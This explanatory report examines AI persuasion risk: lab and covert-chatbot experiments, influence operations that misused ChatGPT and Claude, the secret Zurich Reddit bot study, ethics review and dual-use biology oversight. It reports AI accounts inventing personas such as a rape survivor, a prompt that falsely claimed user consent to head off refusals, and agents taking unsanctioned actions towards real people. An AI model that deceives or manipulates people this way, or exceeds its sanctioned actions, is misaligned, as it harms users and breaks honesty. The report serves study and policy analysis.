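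The framework describes the threshold as exploratory and says it may change substantially. It gives no figure for a "substantial" change in belief, so an outsider who knows that Gemini 3 Pro moved 49% of its opponents on policy, and the cards 31%, can't tell how close the model came to the threshold. For a model that reaches it, DeepMind recommends less than its strictest levels of protection against theft. It reasons that manipulation would do harm relatively slowly and society could defend itself, so the benefits of more expensive security would not justify the harm to innovation.

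OpenAI, by contrast, has dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for handling severe risks. The beta version tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, but the update announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) did not. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the company argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions at "a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its rules against using its products for influence operations and its work on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

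Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Mowshowitz objected more strongly, arguing that OpenAI was thinking of ordinary, reversible persuasion and ignoring the possibility that future models will be far better at it, perhaps good enough to convince other AI systems too. Existing experiments can't settle this dispute. They show that AI already out-persuades experts in text, but also that most of the effect fades within months.

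OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian rules. The framework lists manipulation among four systemic risks and mentions influence operations and election interference. It describes capability levels and pre-release tests for the other three risks, but it has no such levels for manipulation. OpenAI says monitoring after release may work better for this risk than evaluating the model beforehand.

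This argument is reasonable when applied to influence operations. A test of one conversation reveals little about a network of fake accounts, while a company that monitors how customers use its model may notice one person requesting thousands of posts under different names. But monitoring starts only once the model is in use, and it can't cover a model that people download and run on their own computers. It could also miss a single conversation with an important official, although the European definition includes high-stakes decision-makers.

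Unlike testing, monitoring doesn't require anyone to write new instructions for manipulating people each time a model comes out. But it also leaves sensitive material, because the company's logs may contain successful manipulations of people who never agreed to take part in a study.

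## How much would published persuasion research help a real influence operation?

Withholding a prompt, a set of transcripts or a scoring model makes sense only if publishing it would add to what malicious actors can already do. Otherwise, secrecy keeps it from defenders without making anyone safer. How much publication would add, known as marginal uplift, depends on what real operators lack.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, break the likelihood of misuse into three questions. Can someone use an AI system for a given malicious purpose at all (plausibility)? How well does it work, and is it better or cheaper than the alternatives (performance)? Do people actually use it that way (observed use)? They cite an exercise in which a chatbot suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to MIT students. The exercise attracted policymakers' attention, although it had not compared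 the chatbot with an ordinary search engine.

The framework is meant for general-purpose AI systems, but its questions also apply to a dataset or a scoring model. There is little doubt about plausibility, since the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 made small open models about a third more persuasive. Performance outside experiments and observed use are much less certain.

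### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most research on AI persuasion measures how far attitudes change when participants have agreed to talk about a topic, so the chatbot doesn't have to win their attention. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) call this "enforced exposure" in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once participants were used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

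In one group, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation had already turned to a topic like jobs, taxes or automation. The other two groups had the ordinary assistant. In the final survey, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

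The open conversation shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by about 1 point, and the true effect could have been zero. On a broader three-question measure, the open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations and the covert argument moved them by 0.034, which was barely statistically significant.

The assistant seldom had an opportunity to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics news story to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never saw the argument.

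People who did encounter it were not much more persuaded. The estimated effect on them was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The covert mentions were probably too short, typically 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 words about basic income in the open one.

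The two models behind the assistant were persuasive enough when the researchers assigned the topic, moving people by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate test. A covert instruction also worked better when the topic was certain to come up. Before the main experiment, the team paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly favoured social media in half of the conversations. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

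Even this restrained manipulation had a downside for the platform. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they didn't use it significantly less during the study, and they trusted it about as much as other participants did.

The experiment made persuasion easier than normal in some ways, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week. It made persuasion harder in others, because the researchers relied on a cautious instruction without training the model to persuade, and had told participants that they might encounter persuasive information.

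The team used an automated method to make the insertions frequent and natural, and the paper prints the hidden instruction in full, so anyone can copy it. But an influence operation would need a chatbot that thousands of people already talk to every week to use it, and on this evidence it would then move opinion by about a point. Most influence operations don't own a popular chatbot, so publishing the instruction gives them very little.

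### Getting people to listen

Velez and colleagues explain their result with an old idea from political science, that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments on AI persuasion guarantee that participants receive the message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their time and treat the chatbot as a trusted source.

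Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Of the targeted voters, 1.7% replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed for an hour or more. At these rates, targeting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 conversations of at least an hour.

Suppose, for illustration, that one long conversation in ten changes a vote. The campaign then gains 17 to 34 votes. If a published scoring model made the chatbot a third more persuasive, the campaign would gain another 6 to 11. Doubling the response rate would gain another 17 to 34, so the campaign would do better to spend its money on getting more replies.

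Tadepalli also sees no sign of AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because advertisements are not conversations with a chatbot and a party can do badly for many reasons. If chatbots had shifted the vote by one point, the shift would also have been undetectable given a four-point polling error.

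Linch's article for the research organisation Forethought, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), tries to reconcile the experimental and real-world evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems beat professional canvassers and champion debaters in experiments, but the systems' reach and impact in the world look much smaller than that would suggest. Linch gives more weight to the real-world impression and guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a typical person and a typical professional. The guess uses a broad definition of persuasion that includes winning attention and building relationships, which a test with a captive listener leaves out.

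### What it costs to persuade a voter

A propagandist will choose AI only if it costs less or works better than existing methods. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning, using two survey experiments and a simulation of a real campaign. They accounted for both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon gives their estimates as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 for traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million could persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI and 10,000 without it.

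Newer models may have widened that gap. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found, in two experiments with 19,145 people, that seven leading models were more persuasive overall than standard campaign advertisements.

However, most of this saving comes from commercial AI, which a propagandist can buy without reading any persuasion research. The research adds only better technique. If persuading one voter costs $60, and reaching people costs the same whatever the chatbot writes, a scoring model that makes the chatbot a third more persuasive would reduce the cost per persuaded voter to $45. The 2025 reward model achieved that gain for small open models. For the commercial models in that study, the gain was about 6%, which would reduce the cost to about $57.

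These figures are for a campaign that can contact voters openly. A covert foreign operation also has to pay for false identities and replace accounts when platforms close them, so its costs are probably higher with or without AI.

### What documented operations use AI for

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the center recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published was their original work. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and they used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents.

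Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under invented bylines.

OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a six-category scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI had never before disrupted an operation at that level. This weakens Tadepalli's claim that such operations are ineffective, which relied on OpenAI's first report, from 2024, in which none of the five operations scored above 2. But a high rating doesn't show that the material changed anyone's opinion. Some of the evidence also comes from the operators, who had a reason to exaggerate when they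 told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories.

The other influence operations that OpenAI reported in 2026 were less successful. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel promoted by operators in Russia. Its website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia, and it appears to have reached relatively small audiences. The AI-generated part was the social media posts advertising the site, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers operators from China who tried to exploit American worries about data centres and energy prices. OpenAI found no evidence that their posts had spread meaningfully beyond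 the operation's own activity.

A Chinese case also involved paperwork. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations. ChatGPT refused the same person's request for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister.

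Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles. According to Bezhan's *Anthropic Disrupts Iran's Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents*, Iran also tried to use Claude to spy on ethnic minorities and dissidents.

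Anthropic assesses uplift by how much AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of an operation. AI can make a propaganda office much faster and more productive without making its articles more convincing. DiResta accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their influence on public opinion an open question.

The best measurement of impact comes from a study of Storm-1516, the Russian campaign whose fake news sites Icard and colleagues analysed. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and explain it in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. The campaign invented stories about the Ukrainian president's supposed luxuries, such as a villa in Egypt and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery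 for his wife. It put each story online, then used social media influencers to introduce it to communities that wanted to believe it. Eventually real people repeated it without knowing where it came from.

Linvill, Warren and their colleagues tracked 11 of these stories over a year and a half. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the campaign, so the number of posts on X containing both words shows how far that story spread. On average, a story accounted for about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

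That is a large share of attention, but the count doesn't show how many people believed the stories, and it can include posts that mocked or debunked them. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than the campaign's failures. Linvill thinks the campaign's goal was to change what people talk about, not to make them believe the stories. Changing the conversation can influence politicians who mistake it for public opinion.

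### Why publication may add little

None of this work required persuasion research. An operator doesn't need a reward model to write a report for a superior, forge a document or fill a website. The Russian operation with the highest rating relied on a plausible front organisation and employees who believed in their jobs. Storm-1516 relied on influencers who already had followers. Both had ways to reach people, which operators with fake accounts usually lack.

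An operator who did want more persuasive messages could get them more easily than by reusing a research dataset. The 2025 experiments showed that a short instruction to use facts and evidence can work about as well as a trained reward model. Publishing another list of tactics, or another finding that information persuades people, would give that operator almost no additional help.

A campaign like Storm-1516 might learn more from research on attention than research on belief. It needs stories that people will repeat, so a tool that predicts how much a story will be shared could help even if the story convinces nobody. The Reddit classifier built by Hoang and colleagues is partly such a tool, since it accounts for how willing people would be to share a comment.

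### Why the evidence may be misleading

The evidence of use comes only from operations that someone caught. Goldstein and Sastry warn that undetected operations may differ systematically from detected ones, which would bias any conclusion. One reason to expect a difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor only their own customers, while anyone able to train a persuader or run a reward model would probably do so with an open model on a private computer. The operators most likely to benefit from published research are therefore the hardest to observe.

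An operation's messages wouldn't reveal whether a scoring model had selected them. If a model chose one reply out of 12, an investigator would see an ordinary reply and have no way of knowing about the other 11. GoLaxy's plans for mapping Taiwanese public figures became public only through leaked documents.

Experiments may also underestimate what a dishonest operator could do, because researchers have to limit the lies they tell. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o's arguments, one by OpenAI and one that researchers in Zurich ran secretly on a Reddit forum. OpenAI's raters placed the model at about the 78th percentile of human writers. On Reddit, where it invented personal histories such as being a rape victim, it reached the 98th. The tests measured different things, so the gap only suggests that lying made the model more persuasive.

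The argument that nobody listens is weakest for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Their users start conversations voluntarily, often talk for a long time and disclose a lot about themselves. The experiment by Velez and colleagues tested a general assistant, whose users mostly wanted other things. The effects were larger among the heaviest users and those who trusted the platform, but most of these differences could have been chance. A companion might be considerably more persuasive over a year than this assistant was in eight weeks, although nobody in this debate has tested it. To manipulate a companion's users, an influence operation would still need to control the app, or at least the model behind it.

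Small effects can also matter in close elections, as Velez and colleagues point out. If a fifth of 5 million voters use a chatbot, and it moves 1% of those users from one candidate to the other, then 10,000 people switch and the margin changes by 20,000 votes. Some elections are closer than that. However, the researchers would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election, and few chatbot users discuss voting with chatbots. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. The calculation also gives more reason to worry about the companies that run popular chatbots than about foreign operators, who would have to reach those voters some other way.

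### Who would gain the most

Experts can be wrong about who will misuse a technology. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, American officials worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. The focus on hostile states as likely misusers of persuasion research may also be misplaced.

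Published data would be most useful to groups that have people's attention but can't afford an experiment with tens of thousands of participants, such as a fraud ring already talking to hundreds of victims, or the maker of a small companion app that wants its users to spend more. These groups may also have to use small open models, which gain the most from a reward model. A state that runs fake think tanks would gain little from better technique because it has too few listeners. The owner of a popular chatbot has plenty, but could collect its own data on what changes their minds, and more of it than any university.

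Data pairing conversations with changes in belief, and any scoring model or persuader trained on it, could give this group real help, though how much is unknown. A score that predicts opinions on British policy may be useless for predicting whether a lonely person will send money to a stranger, and the fraudster may already be better at predicting that. Researchers can't easily find out by experiment because, as Goldstein and Sastry note, the most informative test of a propaganda tool would be to give it to a real propaganda agency, which would be unethical.

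## Who reviews experiments that manipulate people?

Most universities and some companies have an ethics review board, a committee that examines research on people before it starts. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB. The board checks whether participants will give informed consent, how the experiment could harm them, whether the researchers need to deceive them, and how the researchers will explain any deception afterwards (debriefing). These checks protect participants but do little to prevent anyone from misusing the results.

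### Consenting to an experiment without knowing its purpose

Consent is awkward in persuasion research because people who know exactly how a chatbot will try to influence them may resist it. Researchers therefore often hide part of a study's purpose. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* cites the psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who give the example of telling people a study is about news in general when it is about fake news. In their view, participants must still know they are in a study and agree to the use of their data, and researchers must try not to harm them.

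Velez and colleagues warned participants in their eight-week experiment about persuasive information in general but did not tell them about the chatbot's hidden instruction. Software alerted the team immediately to sensitive or unsafe conversations. Review boards at Yale and Columbia classed the study as exempt, a category for certain low-risk research that doesn't need full review.

Boards can sometimes waive consent. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, sets out the conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risks must be no greater than those of daily life, the question must be impossible to answer by any other method, and the knowledge must be worth the waiver. As soon as possible afterwards, researchers must tell participants what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data. Anyone who studies a community,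 such as a school, also needs permission from whoever is responsible for it.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The forum's members, its volunteer moderators and Reddit itself did not know about the experiment.

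The researchers described their method in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* They randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had changed people's minds.

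The system generated 16 candidate replies to each post. A general-purpose language model then compared them in a knockout tournament, a form of best-of-k selection, and an account posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes.

People on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, so the researchers counted deltas.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
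|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, fine-tuned on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Guessing people's personal characteristics was among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, but it made no clear difference. The fine-tuned model did worst, although it was a single model compared with a mixture of three. The researchers discarded posts that later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478 of the original 1,061. This makes all these figures less certain, because the AI comments may have done better or worse on the missing posts.

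The models also invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers said one of them had checked every comment for harmful content. Either they missed these lies or they didn't consider them harmful.

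The model's instructions for profiling people also contained the lie that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The researchers may have added this to stop the model from refusing the task.

### What the committee had advised

Swissinfo reports that the project went to a faculty ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four proposed studies, and was the only one with AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

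The researchers told nobody in advance and broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They could do so because the committee's recommendations are not legally binding. They still wrote in their abstract that the committee had approved the study.

Stricter rules apply to medical research, which needs approval from an official ethics committee under the Swiss Human Research Act before it starts. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the faculty committee's guide for applicants, explains that the act covers research meant to yield general knowledge about human disease or the human body. Whether the act applies depends on the aim of the research, not its method. An experiment on political argument has neither aim, so it apparently falls outside the act even if it could distress people.

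It was also unclear who was responsible for the experiment. According to the university, the researchers alone were responsible, because the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. If that timeline is right, the lead researcher no longer worked at the university whose committee had advised on the experiment by the time it began.

### The defence and the complaint

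The researchers argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. They pointed out that members of this forum ask to hear opposing arguments, and said the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules. According to BGR, they also called the study low-risk and said it could help online communities defend themselves against malicious AI.

The Zurich team did avoid a weakness of most persuasion experiments, since people on Reddit could ignore the bots. But the later experiment by Velez and colleagues showed that researchers can study covert persuasion in fairly ordinary use with participants who have consented. That experiment could not have tested whether people on a forum would mistake an AI for a person, but the Zurich team could at least have asked the moderators first.

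The Reddit forum's moderators said they would have been willing to talk to the researchers. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator says the team gladly helps researchers, especially those who explain their plans beforehand. The moderators objected that these researchers had not asked, and had manipulated members instead of just observing them. They contrasted this with OpenAI, which had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

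The experiment may also have damaged the forum. Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell University lab that studies online communities, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. If they don't, the forum loses much of its purpose, and debriefing the people who received a comment won't restore it.

By Hurst's criteria, the study should not have gone ahead as it did. She thinks having an AI pose as a trauma therapist probably made the study more than low-risk, and she would have required the moderators' permission. But she admits that, as a member of the committee, she might not have foreseen that the AI would do this.

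AI experiments are generally hard to review because a board approves a plan, and no plan can list everything a language model will write. The board can still set limits beforehand, such as forbidding invented identities, and ask who will check the messages and against what standard.

AI tests without human participants can still put people at risk. In its August 2026 *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned actions towards real people, though it found no evidence of resulting harm.

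### What happened afterwards

The university's first response was mild. According to the moderators, the faculty's ethics commission told them that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It also told them that it had no power to stop publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the study had produced important insights and its risks were minimal.

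Reddit responded more forcefully. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the accounts, and a spokesperson told Research Live that it had since improved its automated detection (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling, but first had to establish whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

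The researchers apologised and decided not to publish, but their abstract was already public. After they withdrew access to it, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had downloaded, so the findings and the description of the method remained available.

The university said the committee intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. That would address the moderators' main complaint. However, the university did not say the committee's advice would become binding, so researchers might still be able to ignore it.

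### Experiments that participants agreed to

Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation also involved a good deal of deception. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in the policy experiments that they were working with local civic organisations. These organisations were fictitious, and the researchers forbade participants to leave the browser window so that no one could look them up. In the investment experiments, participants believed they were trying out a new AI platform and that any bonus they staked would rise or fall in a replay of past markets, but no replay took place.

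But these people had signed up for a study, and the company's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee supervised the work. Independent academics chair this internal committee, which gives some protection against the company approving whatever suits it.

At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it. The quiz is useful because people who do online studies for money may well skip a page of text, and someone who missed the debriefing could leave believing in a supplement that doesn't exist.

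Even so, a quiz can show that people understood the deception, but not that their opinions returned to what they were before. This matters most for the policy experiments, which used real political questions. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that a specific rebuttal can reverse the effect of false claims. A general statement that the chatbot was biased may be less effective.

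Three bodies approved the 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues: an ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute, a research assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute, and MIT's committee on experiments with people. All participants gave informed consent, although in one condition the researchers told a model to use fabricated information. Having three approvals makes it harder for a project to escape oversight when one researcher changes jobs, but it doesn't necessarily triple the scrutiny, since each institution may mainly be checking its own staff.

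Like the Zurich team, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) hid from participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. But these participants knew they were in an experiment and had agreed to it, and Oxford and the AI Security Institute had approved the study. So concealing the AI was not enough on its own to make the Reddit study unacceptable.

Some researchers disclose even more afterwards. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism, the debriefing warned participants that language models can be inaccurate and showed them the instructions given to the chatbot, so they could see how the experiment had tried to influence them.

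### Why boards don't weigh misuse

Almost all the criticism of the Zurich study concerned the people on the forum. Little of it was about how a propagandist might use the results, which an ethics board would not normally ask about either.

In the United States, this limit is part of the Common Rule, the federal regulations on human research. Under section 46.111, a board can approve a study only if it finds, among other things, that the risks to participants are reasonable. The board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. If a university wanted to pay 50,000 people to talk to a chatbot and train a reward model on the results, the board would consider whether the conversations might upset those people, but not whether a fraudster might later use the reward model.

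*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, examines how far this limit extends. The committee recommends that boards also protect people outside a study, such as the family of someone who receives an experimental vaccine, but only when the risk is more than minimal and the harm follows directly from the research. It gives the example of a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. The board should consider stigma for the families, because that would be a direct effect. The possibility that the findings might lead the authorities to watch such families more closely would be too remote to consider.

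By this standard, a board can consider a Reddit user who reads a bot's invented story about rape close enough to the experiment to review the effects on them, even if they never reply. The standard excludes someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using a published reward model, because that loss also depends on the fraudster's decisions. SACHRP treats harm that depends on such a chain of events as remote, even when the researchers could foresee it.

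There are good reasons for the limit. Boards are already busy, and their members may know little about influence operations or fraud. A board that could weigh every consequence could also block a study because it disliked the policies the findings might support. But the rule works less well for software than for knowledge. A finding about persuasion may influence the world slowly and unpredictably, whereas someone can download a model trained to persuade and use it the same day.

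Review boards may never see some of the work most useful to a manipulator. SACHRP notes that research on data that can't identify individuals doesn't count as research on human subjects, so a team could train an outcome predictor on anonymised conversations from earlier studies without seeking approval. The moderators were right that using existing data spares people an experiment they never agreed to, but the resulting model could be just as useful to a fraudster.

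The Common Rule also applies mainly to research that federal agencies carry out or pay for. A company that funds its own persuasion experiments can generally decide for itself whether to have a review board and what it should consider.

Boards leave some specialised risks to other bodies. SACHRP mentions radiation safety committees and the biosafety committees that review work with hazardous organisms. Persuasion research has no standard equivalent. The UK AI Security Institute partly fills this gap by withholding transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects, but its policy covers only its own work. Elsewhere, the researchers usually decide what to release, and they want to publish. *The AI's Poker Face* acknowledges in its ethics statement that its findings could inform more effective manipulation, and concludes that the main benefit is greater transparency. That is probably right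 for this study, but a team with a much more dangerous model could write the same statement.

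## What does dual-use biology show about controlling risky research?

Biology already has special reviews for research that someone could misuse. Since 2004, the US government has tried an advisory board, reviews of individual projects, a pause in funding and finally a ban. Its term for the most worrying work is dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

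### Seven kinds of experiment and an advisory board

After the anthrax letters of 2001, many people worried that published biology research might help a terrorist. In 2004, a US National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published the Fink report. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective, help a pathogen spread or help it evade detection. It defined each kind by what the experiment would achieve and named no pathogens.

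The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves, largely through universities' existing biosafety committees. It also recommended a national advisory board, and the government soon set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board can recommend that a journal leave details out of a paper, but it can't require this. In 2007 the board drew up its own list of seven categories, and the funding ban of 2026 uses almost the same ones.

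### Two bird flu papers

The board's best-known case began in 2011, when two teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Both had altered the virus so that it could pass between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research, which was finished before the board considered how someone might misuse it.

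In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The science writer Zimmer reproduced the recommendations in full. The government passed them on to the journals as a request, which CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called unprecedented. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.)

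Redaction also required a secure way to share the missing details with people who monitor bird flu, since they might need them. According to official statements collected by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012), the government was working on such a system for people with a legitimate need, but it was not running when the papers were published.

This was difficult because someone would have had to decide which laboratories, many of them outside the United States, had a legitimate need for the details, and then prevent all of them from passing the details on. The World Health Organization was also concerned that the research could undermine a 2011 agreement on sharing flu viruses. A country that had supplied samples might well object if American officials decided who could read the results. Fouchier had also already described his main finding at a conference, so competent virologists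 knew the result was possible.

The board met again in March 2012 to review revised versions of both papers. According to *NIH Statement* (2012), reposted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, the board considered the researchers' clarifications, flu experts' views, unpublished data on the disease and security information. It then recommended full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Scientist reported that the NIH director and the health secretary agreed in April.

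The board had new information, so changing its advice was not necessarily a mistake. But its members were still divided over Fouchier's paper after months of work and access to security briefings. A journal editor deciding whether to publish a persuasion dataset would usually have neither that much time nor access to such briefings.

The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before he could send his paper abroad for publication, because European Union rules restrict exports of dual-use technology. Fouchier replied that his team would "never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He eventually applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. Otherwise he might have faced up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding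 the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

Erasmus challenged the export licence requirement in court and lost in September 2013. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies in the Netherlands would also need a permit. An appeal court annulled the ruling in 2015, but only because Erasmus already had its licence and therefore had no case. (Slides hosted by UNODA (2021), the UN disarmament office, date the annulment to 22 June, while Arms Control Law dates it to 15 July.) So the courts never settled whether a government can require an export licence for a scientific paper.

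### From extra review to a ban

On 29 March 2012, as the board began its second meeting on the flu papers, the US government announced its first DURC policy. Akst's *Risky Research Review* reports that federal agencies had to review all the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins. Flu researchers had voluntarily stopped their transmission experiments, and Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that they resumed only in January 2013. The government has changed its rules several times since.

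| Date | Measure | Research covered | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | First DURC policy | 15 pathogens and toxins | Federal agencies review what they fund |
| 2014 | DURC policy for institutions | The same 15 | Universities review their own projects too |
| 2014 | Funding pause | Some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | No new federal money |
| 2017 | Pandemic pathogen framework | Research likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Health department panel reviews projects before funding |
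| 2024 | Combined policy | A wider range of pathogens and experiments | More projects need special review |
| May 2025 | Executive order | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Suspension of funding until new rules exist |
| July 2026 | Current policy | Any biological agent | Ban on federal funding, with review of borderline projects |

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Researchers often do this to learn which natural strains to watch for or how to design vaccines. The 2014 pause followed accidents with dangerous samples at federal laboratories, and the government lifted it when the 2017 framework was ready.

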